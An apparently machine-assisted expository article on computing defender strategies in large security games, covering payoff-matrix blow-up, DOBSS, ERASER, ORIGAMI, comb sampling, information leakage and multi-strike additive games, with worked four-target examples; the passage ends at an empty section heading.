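# Large payoff matrices in security games: how defender strategies are computed

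## Why security games have such large payoff matrices

A security game is a game-theory model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, patrols or checkpoints to protect everything of value, and an attacker, who chooses what to strike. Researchers use these games to work out how a police force or similar agency should spread its people among the places it protects. The answer is usually a set of probabilities, such as guarding one terminal on 70 percent of mornings and another on 30 percent.

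The textbook way to find those probabilities starts from a table called the payoff matrix (sometimes "cost matrix"), which has one entry for every pairing of an attacker action with a defender action. In a security game this table grows very fast. With ten guards and a hundred places to put them, it takes up petabytes. Most methods that researchers have developed for large security games find the probabilities without writing out the whole table.

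### Who uses these models

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a system named ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) in August 2007 to decide which inbound roads should have a vehicle checkpoint. In November they extended it to the dog teams that patrol the terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain et al., 2008) explains that the airport did not have enough officers to watch every road and terminal, and that anyone planning an attack could study the schedule for weeks. The police had been alternating their checkpoints, on one day and off the next, a pattern that a patient observer can learn almost as easily as a fixed schedule.

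The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover armed officers on commercial flights, had the same difficulty on a larger scale. US airlines flew about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day, far more than the service could staff. Its system, IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling), went into limited use in October 2009, according to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010).

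A dispatcher asked to make up an irregular schedule is likely to slip into patterns, because people are poor at producing random sequences. Rolling dice gives every target the same protection, so an intelligent attacker simply goes for the most valuable one, as Tsai, Rathi and colleagues (2009) point out in *IRIS*. Pita and colleagues compared an even lottery with ARMOR's weighted one, using the airport's own game. On one Friday's data, six dog teams assigned by the even lottery scored −1.47 for the police, while three teams assigned by ARMOR scored 1.37. These scores are payoffs inside the model, so they show how much the weighting matters if the model is right about attackers. The police also made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, but nobody ran a controlled comparison, and the researchers do not credit the software with the arrests.

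### Players, strategies and a game with four targets

Targets are the places or things an attacker might strike, and the defender's resources are the guards, dogs or checkpoints. A pure strategy is one complete choice by a player. For the defender, it is an allocation of all the resources, such as "dogs at terminals 1, 3 and 6", and for the attacker, it is the target or set of targets to strike. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and an agency carries it out by drawing one allocation at random from this distribution each day. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. When strategies are mixed, players care about their average payoff. A game is zero-sum if the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss, and general-sum otherwise.

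A small zero-sum game shows all of this. Let there be four targets, A, B, C and D, worth 2, 3, 4 and 6. The defender protects two of them, the attacker strikes two, and the attacker gains the worth of each struck target that has no protection. This is an additive payoff, a sum of separate contributions from the targets, and it follows the rule that Emadi and Bhattacharya (2019), in *On Security Games with Additive Utility*, use for attacks on the links of a network. Each player has six pairs to choose from, so the payoff matrix is 6 by 6:

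| Attacker strikes | Defender protects A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A, C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| A, D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B, C | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| B, D | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, D | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

For example, if the attacker strikes B and D while the defender protects A and C, both strikes succeed and the entry is 3 + 6 = 9.

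If the defender always protects the same pair, the best choice is C and D, the two most valuable targets, and an attacker who knows this takes A and B for 5. Drawing one of the six pairs with equal probability does no better, because each target is then protected half the time and the attacker strikes C and D for an average of (4 + 6)/2 = 5. The defender can do considerably better by drawing some pairs more often than others.

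### The linear program and the value

Finding the right weights is a linear program, that is, a problem of making a linear expression as small or as large as possible under linear constraints. Write M(i, j) for the matrix entry in attacker row i and defender column j, x(j) for the probability that the defender plays column j, and v for the most that the attacker can gain on average. The defender then solves:

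```
minimize    v
subject to  sum over j of M(i, j) · x(j)  ≤  v    for every attacker row i
            sum over j of x(j)  =  1
            x(j)  ≥  0                             for every defender column j
```

Each row of the matrix contributes one constraint. For the row in which the attacker strikes C and D it reads

```
10·x(AB) + 6·x(AC) + 4·x(AD) + 6·x(BC) + 4·x(BD) + 0·x(CD)  ≤  v
```

and the five other rows look similar. The constraints together force v to be at least as large as the attacker's average gain from the best reply, and minimizing v pushes that best reply down as far as it will go. Nothing in the program depends on the game being about security. It solves any zero-sum game for which someone can supply the matrix.

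Here the minimum is v = 3.2. One mixed strategy that achieves it protects C and D with probability 5/15, B and C with probability 4/15, A and D with probability 3/15, and B and D with probability 3/15. Weighting the entries in any row of the table by these probabilities and adding them gives 48/15 = 3.2, so the attacker's expected gain is the same whichever pair he strikes. The defender never uses the other two of the six columns. Game theorists call the pure strategies played with positive probability the support, which here contains four strategies.

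The attacker also solves a linear program, with the inequalities reversed. It maximizes v, subject to the attacker's expected payoff being at least v against every defender column, and the optimal value is again 3.2. In one optimal strategy, the attacker strikes A and B with probability 5/15, A and D with 4/15, A and C with 3/15, and B and C with 3/15. In total, he strikes A, the least valuable target, 80 percent of the time and D, the most valuable, about 27 percent of the time, because a sensible defender leaves A open far more often.

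John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that the two programs agree for every finite zero-sum game, and the number they agree on is the value of the game. Emadi and Bhattacharya's formula for additive games gives the same 3.2 from the four worths, without the matrix. It multiplies the two strikes by the two targets left unprotected, then divides by the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6.

The value can also be used to measure how far a strategy is from optimal. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the value an opponent's best response gains against it. An opponent can gain 5 against the even lottery over six pairs, so its exploitability is 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. An optimal strategy has exploitability zero. When a game is too large to solve exactly, exploitability is the measure to use for judging a strategy, although computing it requires finding the opponent's best response, which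 can itself be hard.

### Moving first

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The two optimal strategies above form one. The concept suits games in which players choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. But an attacker who has watched the airport for weeks knows the defender's probabilities, though not which option the defender will draw today. A Stackelberg model, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, describes this situation. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker observes it and responds as well as he can.

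In a zero-sum game, it makes no difference whether the attacker has been watching the defender. The defender's linear program already assumes the worst reply, so the defender concedes 3.2 either way. In a general-sum game it can matter a good deal, and real security problems are often general-sum. For example, Pita and colleagues note that even an attacker whom the police catch may benefit from the publicity.

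Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, illustrate the point with a game of two choices each. In every cell the defender's payoff comes first and the attacker's second:

| | Defender plays a | Defender plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays c | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Attacker plays d | 4, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the players move at the same time, the defender prefers a whatever the attacker does, so the attacker chooses c and the defender gets 2. If the defender first commits to playing a and b with equal probability, the attacker prefers d, which gives an average payoff of 1, compared with 0.5 for c. The defender's average payoff then rises to 3.5.

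The defender can do slightly better by playing *a* more often, up to two times in three. Then *c* and *d* both give the attacker 2/3, and the defender gets 11/3, or about 3.67, if the attacker picks *d*. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that he does: the defender commits to the best mixed strategy, the attacker responds optimally, and ties go the defender's way. Dropping the tie-breaking assumption makes little difference in a game like this, because the defender can play *a* very slightly less than two times in three, which makes *d* strictly better for the attacker and barely lowers the defender's payoff. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium also always exists, whereas an equilibrium may not exist if ties go against the defender.

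### Where the size comes from

The 6 by 6 matrix above is small because four targets have only six pairs. The number of ways to place m identical resources on n targets, at most one to a target, is the binomial coefficient "n choose m". The dog patrols at Los Angeles airport still had only 784 possible assignments. The largest matrix that Pita and colleagues built for a single kind of attacker had 784 defender strategies and 8 attacker strategies, one for each of seven terminals and one for staying at home.

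In *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) compare those roughly 800 assignments with the 1.7 × 10¹³ that are possible with 100 targets and 10 resources. If the attacker strikes one target, the matrix has 100 rows, and at 8 bytes an entry each player's payoffs take up about 14 petabytes. The table below shows the same calculation for other numbers of resources on 100 targets.

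| Resources | Defender pure strategies | Storage for one player's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 kilobytes |
| 2 | 4,950 | 4 megabytes |
| 5 | 75 million | 60 gigabytes |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 14 petabytes |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 430 zettabytes |

This all assumes the attacker has a single strike. In the additive games of Emadi and Bhattacharya, the attacker also chooses a subset, so the numbers of rows and columns grow in the same way. With 100 targets, ten defender resources and ten strikes, the matrix would have about 3 × 10²⁶ entries.

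An air marshal who flies out has to fly on somewhere else, so researchers model marshals' assignments as schedules. A schedule is a set of targets that one resource can cover together, such as three connecting flights, and a joint schedule assigns schedules to all the resources at once. Schedules can make the game smaller. Tsai and colleagues give an example in which three guards must cover 20 targets in ten fixed pairs, which leaves 120 joint schedules. If each guard could cover any one of the 20 targets, there would be 1,140 options. But schedules can make the game much larger when they far outnumber the targets. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, 2010) considers 100 flights, schedules of three flights and 10 marshals. There can be up to 100,000 schedules, and choosing 10 of them gives about 2.8 × 10⁴³ combinations. If the schedules are spread evenly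 over the flights, a rule against putting two marshals on one flight would remove about 99% of these combinations and still leave around 3 × 10⁴¹.

The attacker can have a huge number of strategies even when there is only one target, if his route matters. After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, the city's police began placing inspection checkpoints on its roads. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, model this as a game on a network in which the defender puts checkpoints on edges (streets) and the attacker picks a route from an entry point to a target. The attacker succeeds if there is no checkpoint on his route.

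One example is a network of 20 nodes in which every node connects directly to every other. It has 190 edges, so there are about 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints. A route between two given nodes may pass through any of the other 18 in any order, which allows about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ routes. There are 380 ways to pick a start and a finish, for a total of about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes.

Street maps have far fewer connections per node than this, but many more nodes. The simplified map of southern Mumbai that the same researchers use has about 250 intersections and 600 streets, which allow about 1.5 × 10²¹ allocations of ten checkpoints.

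### Why a fast solver does not help

Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in their size, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of variables and constraints. In a security game, however, the linear program is much larger than the description of the game. The defender's program has one variable for every column of the matrix, so with 100 targets and 10 resources it has 1.7 × 10¹³ variables. The game itself takes only about 400 numbers to describe, namely four payoffs per target (for each player, one if the target is protected and one if it is not), plus the number of resources. Adding an eleventh resource multiplies the number of columns by about eight without lengthening that description. Doubling the game to 200 targets and 20 resources gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ columns, which is more than the square of the original number. A method that takes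 time polynomial in the size of the matrix therefore takes time exponential in the number of resources.

The standard methods for general-sum games have the same weakness. One of them, which Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006, solves one linear program for each of the attacker's pure strategies. This is enough because the attacker always has a pure strategy among his best responses. Each program finds the defender's best mixed strategy under the constraint that the program's pure strategy is a best response for the attacker.

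The two-by-two game above requires two programs, one for each attacker action. For the attacker to play c, the defender must play a with probability at least 2/3, and the defender's best payoff is 2. For the attacker to play d, the defender must play a with probability at most 2/3, and the best payoff is 11/3. The method keeps the larger payoff. This takes time polynomial in the size of the matrix, but Korzhyk (2013) points out in *Security Games* that it is inefficient when the matrix is exponentially larger than a concise description of the game. With 100 targets and one strike there are only 100 programs, but each has 1.7 × 10¹³ variables.

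The solver inside ARMOR was DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which Paruchuri and colleagues designed to replace the many programs with a single one. Its main purpose was to cope with several types of attacker at once, though the workings are easiest to see with one. Write A(i, j) for the attacker's payoff and D(i, j) for the defender's. Let y(i) be 1 if the attacker plays row i and 0 if he does not, let b be the attacker's best available payoff, and let Z be a very large constant. The program is:

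```
maximize    sum over i and j of D(i, j) · x(j) · y(i)
subject to  sum over j of x(j) = 1,   x(j) ≥ 0
            sum over i of y(i) = 1,   y(i) is 0 or 1
            0  ≤  b − sum over j of A(i, j) · x(j)  ≤  (1 − y(i)) · Z    for every row i
```

The left half of the last line makes b at least as large as the attacker's payoff from every row. For the row he plays, y(i) = 1 and the right half becomes zero, so his payoff from that row must be exactly b, which makes it a best response. For all other rows, Z is so large that the right half has no effect. The objective multiplies two unknowns together, which ordinary solvers handle poorly, so DOBSS replaces each product x(j) · y(i) with a new variable z(i, j). The result is a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers), which commercial software can solve.

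That substitution requires one continuous variable for every cell of the matrix. The airport's 784 by 8 game needs 6,272 of them, which is easily manageable. A game with 100 targets and 10 resources would need 1.7 × 10¹⁵.

Kiekintveld and colleagues tested DOBSS on a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. It solved the airport game in 0.94 seconds and a small air marshal problem with about 6,000 defender strategies in 4.74 seconds. On a larger air marshal problem with about 85,000 strategies, it ran out of memory after about seven minutes. On random games with five resources, it took an average of 4.68 minutes with 20 targets and ran out of memory with more.

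Computers have improved a great deal since 2009, but better hardware only modestly increases the size of game that DOBSS can solve. If memory use grows in proportion to the number of variables, a thousand times as much memory would let DOBSS handle about 60 targets instead of 20, with the number of resources still at five.

Nearly all of this effort goes into columns that the solution does not use. A linear program of this form always has an optimal solution that uses no more columns than there are attacker rows. So if an attacker can strike one of 100 targets and the defender has 10 resources to protect them, the defender has an optimal mixed strategy that uses at most 100 of the 17 trillion possible allocations.

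## Replacing the matrix with coverage probabilities

When the attacker strikes only one target and each of the defender's resources can go anywhere, the payoff matrix is extremely repetitive. Here is the four-target game again, with worths of 2, 3, 4 and 6 and two guards, but with one strike instead of two:

| Attacker strikes | Defender protects A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
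| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each row contains only two different numbers, because the payoff depends only on whether the attacked target has a guard. If the attacker strikes D, his average payoff is 6 times the total probability of the three columns that leave D open. The defender can move probability among those three columns without changing that average.

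So the only thing that matters about a mixed strategy is how often it protects each target. The coverage probability of a target t, written c(t), is the total probability of all the allocations that put a resource on t. The list of these probabilities, one per target, is the coverage vector. Each target also has four payoffs. Write Ap(t) and Au(t) for what the attacker gets from striking t when it is protected and unprotected, and Dp(t) and Du(t) for what the defender gets. The average payoffs from a strike on t are then

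```
attacker:   A(t)  =  c(t) · Ap(t)  +  (1 − c(t)) · Au(t)
defender:   D(t)  =  c(t) · Dp(t)  +  (1 − c(t)) · Du(t)
```

Kiekintveld and colleagues, who introduced this form in 2009, give the example of a target with Ap = −10, Au = 30, Dp = 5 and Du = −20. If a guard covers the target half the time, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it is 10 and the defender's is −7.5.

With coverage probabilities, a game with n targets and m resources takes 4n payoffs to describe, while the matrix needs n times "n choose m" entries for each player. The defender's strategy takes n numbers instead of "n choose m", so a game with 100 targets and 10 resources needs 100 probabilities instead of 17 trillion. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, observe that every efficient method for games with additive payoffs relies on this representation. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone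 Attacks* (2025) uses it for the version of its game without a sequence of attacks.

In a zero-sum game, the defender's linear program becomes very short. For the four targets it is:

```
minimize    v
subject to  2 · (1 − c(A))  ≤  v
            3 · (1 − c(B))  ≤  v
            4 · (1 − c(C))  ≤  v
            6 · (1 − c(D))  ≤  v
            c(A) + c(B) + c(C) + c(D)  ≤  2,   each c between 0 and 1
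```

### ERASER

For general-sum games, Kiekintveld and colleagues wrote a mixed-integer program called ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources). It has the same structure as DOBSS, the solver used in the airport system, but without the allocations. Let y(t) be 1 if the attacker strikes t and 0 otherwise. Let d be the defender's payoff, b the attacker's best available payoff, and Z a constant larger than the difference between any two payoffs.

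```
maximize    d
subject to  y(t) is 0 or 1 for every t,     sum over t of y(t)  =  1
            0 ≤ c(t) ≤ 1  for every t,      sum over t of c(t)  ≤  m
            d − D(t)  ≤  (1 − y(t)) · Z          for every t
            0  ≤  b − A(t)  ≤  (1 − y(t)) · Z    for every t
```

The first line of constraints requires the attacker to choose exactly one target. The second requires c(t) to be a probability and limits total coverage to the number of resources.

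In the third line, the right-hand side is zero for the attacked target, so d can be at most the defender's payoff there. Since the program maximizes d, d equals that payoff at the optimum. For every other target, Z is so large that the constraint has no effect. Bounding d from above avoids the products of unknowns that made DOBSS need a variable for every cell of the matrix.

As in DOBSS, the last line makes the attacked target a best response for the attacker. If several targets tie, the program sets y to 1 for whichever is best for the defender, as a strong Stackelberg equilibrium requires. The program has 2n + 2 unknowns, or 202 for a game with 100 targets.

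Suppose the example target above is target 1, and a second target has Ap = −10, Au = 10, Dp = 2 and Du = −4. With one guard, the defender does best by covering target 1 with probability 2/3 and target 2 with probability 1/3, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 3.33 from either target. The defender's expected payoff is −3.33 if target 1 is attacked and −2 if target 2 is attacked, so the program sets y(2) = 1 and d = −2.

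Integer programs can take exponential time in the worst case. Korzhyk avoided this by solving one small linear program per target. Conitzer and Sandholm's method similarly solves one per attacker strategy, but Korzhyk's programs use coverage probabilities as the unknowns. The program for target t maximizes D(t), subject to no other target giving the attacker more than A(t). In the two-target example, the two programs give −3.33 and −2, and the method keeps the larger, −2. The number of unknowns in each program grows only in proportion to the number of targets, so the whole method runs in polynomial time.

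### ORIGAMI

Many security games can be solved without an integer program because they satisfy a condition on the payoffs. For every target, the defender strictly prefers that the target is guarded if it is attacked (Dp > Du), and the attacker strictly prefers that it is unguarded (Au > Ap). This condition is weaker than zero-sum, because the sizes of the defender's and attacker's gains and losses can be unrelated.

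For such games, Kiekintveld and colleagues devised ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference), which needs no optimization software at all. It works with the attack set, meaning the targets that tie for the attacker's best payoff. To hold the attacker down to a payoff of x, a target with Au above x needs coverage of at least

```
(Au − x) / (Au − Ap)
```

ORIGAMI lowers x in steps and gives every target in the attack set exactly this much coverage:

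1. Sort the targets by Au, from highest to lowest. Start with the top target in the attack set and no coverage anywhere.
2. Lower x to the Au of the next target, raise the coverage in the attack set to match, and add the next target to the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until the next step would need more resources than remain, until some target would reach coverage 1, or until no targets are left to add.
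4. If resources remain and no target has reached coverage 1, spread them over the attack set in proportion to 1/(Au − Ap), which lowers the payoff from every target in the set by the same amount. If a target reaches coverage 1 first, stop there.

In the four-target game a guard stops an attack completely, so Ap is zero and the coverage formula is 1 − x/Au. Each line of this table gives the coverage after one step:

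| Attacker's payoff x | A | B | C | D | Resources used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.6 | 0.733 | 2 |

By the fourth line, all four targets are in the attack set and half a resource is left. Lowering x by one more unit would take 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 1.25 resources, so the remaining half lowers x by 0.4, to 1.6.

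With one guard instead of two, lowering the attacker's payoff to 2 would take 1.5 resources in total, so ORIGAMI stops at the previous step, with 0.75 in use. It spreads the remaining quarter of a resource over B, C and D, which lowers the attacker's payoff to 2.67. A gets no protection because it is worth only 2 to the attacker.

A target's coverage can also reach 1 before the resources run out. Suppose there are two guards again, but a strike on D is worth 3 to the attacker even when D is protected. D then reaches full coverage when x is 3, and no arrangement of guards can reduce the attacker's payoff further. C then needs coverage of 0.25 and B needs none, so three quarters of a resource is left over.

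ORIGAMI uses the defender's payoffs only to determine which of the tied targets the attacker will strike, yet it finds the defender's best strategy in a general-sum game. Any other coverage vector must leave at least one target in the final attack set with no more coverage than ORIGAMI gave it, because the resources are all in use or the target already has full coverage. That target still gives the attacker at least x, so whatever he strikes must also give him at least x. This rules out targets outside the attack set. A target inside it gives him x or more only if its coverage is no higher than ORIGAMI's, and because of the payoff condition, the defender then does no better there than under ORIGAMI's coverage.

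The argument uses both halves of the condition. If guards made every attack worse for the defender, for example by dying without stopping it, the best plan would be to deploy none. ERASER finds that plan, but ORIGAMI would still deploy every guard.

### How fast these methods run

Kiekintveld and colleagues tested the methods on random games with five resources and a varying number of targets, averaging over 20 games for each size. They drew four whole-number payoffs for each target, with Dp and Au between 0 and 100 and Du and Ap between −100 and 0. All the methods are exact, so the tests compared their time and memory use. They also ran the airport's dog patrol game and two air marshal problems that combined public flight data with hypothetical payoffs. For the air marshal problems they used ERASER-C, which extends ERASER to handle schedules.

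| Game | Defender allocations | DOBSS | ERASER or ERASER-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 targets, 5 resources | 15,504 | 4.68 minutes | 0.002 seconds |
| Airport dog patrols | 784 | 0.94 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Air marshals, small | about 6,000 | 4.74 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Air marshals, large | about 85,000 | out of memory after 7 minutes | 1.57 seconds |

The gain is small at the airport, where the matrix was already manageable. On the random games, the gain is a factor of about 140,000, and it grows with the number of targets.

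On games with 25 resources and 3,000 targets, which have more than 10⁶⁰ allocations, ERASER took 13.3 minutes and ORIGAMI took seconds. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 resources, ORIGAMI finished in 1.51 hours. ERASER's times might differ with other payoffs, because the difficulty of an integer program depends on its numbers. ORIGAMI adds each target to the attack set at most once, whatever the payoffs are.

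It does update the coverage of the whole attack set each time, however, so its running time grows with the square of the number of targets. Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, found a way around this. Once the attacker's final payoff q is known, the coverage of every target follows from one formula. If guards stop attacks completely, the coverage is 1 − q/Au, or zero where that is negative. The coverage probabilities have to add up to m, so if the k most valuable targets are the ones with any coverage,

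```
q  =  (k − m) / (sum of 1/Au over those k targets)
```

In the four-target game with two guards, k is 4 and q = 2/1.25 = 1.6, as before. Only k has to be found, and this doesn't require sorting the targets. The algorithm takes the median Au of the undecided targets and computes q as if every target at or above the median were covered. If q is lower than the Au of some target left out, that target needs coverage too, so the algorithm keeps the upper half covered and repeats the step on the lower half. If q is higher than the Au of some included target, the algorithm discards the lower half and repeats the step on the upper half.

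With worths of 2, 3, 4 and 6 for targets A, B, C and D, the algorithm first tries covering only C and D, which gives q = 0. This is too low because B is uncovered and worth 3. Adding B gives q = 1/0.75 = 1.33, which is still below A's worth of 2, so the algorithm adds A and gets q = 1.6. Each round handles about half as many undecided targets as the one before, so the total work is proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 + ..., which is less than 2n.

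When a protected target can still be worth something to the attacker, Lerma and colleagues sort all 2n attacker payoffs and search for q by repeated halving, in time proportional to n log n. A final pass handles the case where the attacker's best target has full coverage. The defender may then gain by reducing coverage at another target, where an attack would do less harm, until the attacker is indifferent between the two. The paper proves these bounds but contains no timings. For a million targets, n² is 10¹² and n log n is about 2 × 10⁷.

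### Turning coverage into allocations

All of these algorithms produce a coverage vector, but a police commander needs to know where to send people today, and guards cannot be 73 percent at D. The vector is usable only if some mixed strategy over real allocations protects each target exactly as often as the vector specifies.

When resources can go anywhere, some mixed strategy always produces any given coverage probabilities that add up to m. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove this with a geometric argument. The vectors of n numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to m form a solid shape with flat sides, and every point in such a shape is a weighted average of its corners. At a corner, at least n − 1 of the numbers must be 0 or 1, and because m is a whole number, the last one must be too. Each corner therefore has exactly m ones and is an allocation, and the weights in the average are the probabilities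 of a mixed strategy.

The proof does not give a quick way to find the weights. Kiekintveld and colleagues used a linear program with one unknown for each allocation, so it again has 17 trillion columns. Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010) introduced a much simpler method, comb sampling, in *Urban Security*, a paper on protecting targets in a city's road network. Comb sampling lays the coverage probabilities end to end along a line of length m, draws one random number u between 0 and 1, and protects the targets at positions u, u + 1, u + 2, ..., u + m − 1.

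In the four-target game, A takes up the line from 0 to 0.2, B from 0.2 to 0.667, C from 0.667 to 1.267, and D from 1.267 to 2. The draw then works out as follows:

| Random number u | First guard | Second guard | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | A | C | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.267 | B | C | 1/15 |
| 0.267 to 0.667 | B | D | 0.4 |
| 0.667 to 1 | C | D | 1/3 |

B appears in the second and third rows, with a total probability of 1/15 + 0.4 = 0.467, as required. No target can get two guards, because no target's stretch is longer than 1 and the positions are exactly 1 apart. With n targets there are at most n different allocations, since the allocation changes only when a position crosses from one target's stretch into the next. For 100 targets and 10 resources, the defender draws from at most 100 allocations and never lists the others.

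Korzhyk uses a different conversion, which also works when some resources can protect only certain targets. It starts from a table with a row for each resource and a column for each target, where each entry is the probability of sending that resource to that target. No row or column adds up to more than 1. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any such table is a weighted average of tables of zeros and ones with at most one 1 in each row and column, and each of those is an allocation. The computation takes time at most proportional to (m + n)^4.5, which is polynomial but much slower than comb sampling.

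If the payoffs change a little, an agency may want to revise its coverage without reassigning everybody. Comb sampling does this poorly, because a small change to A's coverage shifts the stretches of all the targets after it. *Dimension-Free Correlated Sampling for the Hypersimplex* (Naor, Raju and colleagues, 2025) gives a sampling method that limits the disruption. The expected number of targets on which the old and new draws differ is at most proportional to log m times the total change in coverage, however many targets there are. The paper is aimed at computing problems such as cache management, but the task is the same.

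### When the attacker can see one of the guards

Many mixed strategies usually produce the same coverage vector. The strategy in the previous section protects {C, D} with probability 5/15, {B, C} with 4/15, and {A, D} and {B, D} with 3/15 each, which gives exactly the coverage that ORIGAMI found. Against an attacker who knows only the coverage probabilities, this strategy and the comb-sampled one both limit his expected payoff to 1.6.

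Comb sampling is the worse of the two strategies for the defender if the attacker can check whether A has a guard before he strikes. A has a guard a fifth of the time, and under comb sampling the other guard is then always at C, so the attacker strikes D for 6. The rest of the time he can strike A for 2, and his average is 2.8. Under the other strategy, a guard at A means that the other guard is at D, so the attacker's best target is C for 4, and his average is 2.4.

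In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) study this problem in another game with four targets and two resources, where the defender's payoff is 0 if nothing leaks. When the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard, the defender gets −4/3 from one way of carrying out the optimal coverage and −8/9 from another. The best strategy gives −1/3, but a method that optimizes coverage first and chooses allocations afterwards cannot find it, because that strategy always protects target 1 and so has a different coverage vector.

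The defender's payoff here depends on how often each pair of targets is guarded at the same time. With n targets there are only about n² of these pair probabilities, but Xu and colleagues proved that optimizing over the ones that real allocations can produce is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. The problem is no longer hard if only a few targets can leak.

A less demanding precaution is to keep the optimal coverage but make patrols as unpredictable as possible by choosing the mixed strategy with the greatest entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is). Xu, Tambe and colleagues (2017), in *The Curse of Correlation in Security Games and Principle of Max-Entropy*, give an example with two rangers patrolling four areas of a park. Three patrol plans are enough to achieve the required coverage, but a poacher who watches one area in the morning can then always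 find an unguarded one in the afternoon. With the maximum-entropy strategy, he learns much less from watching. His morning observation shifts the afternoon's coverage probabilities by a total of 0.17 across the four areas, compared with 1.31 under the three-plan strategy.

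## Games in which the attacker strikes several targets

Korzhyk cites the September 11 attacks and the 2008 Mumbai attacks, which each hit several places at once, as the reason for studying attackers with more than one strike. The attacker chooses a subset of the targets to strike, and the defender chooses a subset to guard. With n targets, m guards and k simultaneous strikes, the payoff matrix has "n choose k" rows and "n choose m" columns.

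Write w(t) for the worth of target t. In the additive games of Emadi and Bhattacharya, the matrix entry for attack i and allocation j is

```
M(i, j)  =  sum of w(t) over the targets t that are in attack i and not in allocation j
```

Let a(t) be the attack probability of target t, meaning the total probability of all the attacks that include it. The attack probabilities add up to k, as the coverage probabilities c(t) add up to m. The two players draw independently, so the attacker finds t unguarded and strikes it with probability a(t) · (1 − c(t)). The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the attacker's expected payoff is

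```
sum over t of  a(t) · (1 − c(t)) · w(t)
```

With 100 targets, ten guards and ten strikes, 200 probabilities, one per target for each player, replace a matrix of 3 × 10²⁶ entries. Comb sampling then turns each player's list of probabilities into an actual choice of ten targets.

### Why the attacker prefers cheap targets

A guard at t saves the defender a(t) · w(t) on average. A defender who knew the attack probabilities would guard the m targets where this product is largest, leaving the attacker with the sum of the n − m smallest products. If one target's product rises above the others, the defender guards that target, so the extra attack probability gains the attacker nothing. The attacker therefore does best to make the products equal across the most valuable targets, which means striking the less valuable of these more often.

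In the game with worths 2, 3, 4 and 6, two guards and two strikes, the attacker makes worth times attack probability equal the same number x at every target. The attack probabilities are then x/2, x/3, x/4 and x/6. They add up to 1.25x, which must equal 2, so x is 1.6. The defender can remove two of the four products by guarding two targets, which leaves the attacker 2 × 1.6 = 3.2. The defender's best coverage is the same as in the one-strike game, where the value was 1.6.

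Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) prove a general form of this doubling in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. Multiplying the attack probabilities in an equilibrium of the one-strike game by k gives an equilibrium of the k-strike game with the same coverage, as long as none of the resulting probabilities exceeds 1.

With three strikes, that condition fails because the attack probabilities would be 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and A's exceeds 1. The attacker instead strikes A with certainty and spreads the other two strikes over B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.889, 0.667 and 0.444. The product for each of these three targets is now 2/0.75 = 2.667. A's product is only 2, so the defender guards two of the other three targets, and the attacker gets 2 + 2.667 = 14/3, or about 4.67.

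The defender has to change the coverage too. The old coverage puts 0.2 of a guard on A and gives the attacker 1.6 from every target, or 4.8 from three strikes. Moving that 0.2 to the other three targets raises the attacker's payoff from A to 2 and lowers his payoff from each of the others to 1.333. He strikes A and two others, so he gains 0.4 on A and loses 0.533 on the other two. With only two strikes, he would gain 0.4 and lose 0.267, so the defender would be wrong to leave A open.

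### The three cases of the formula

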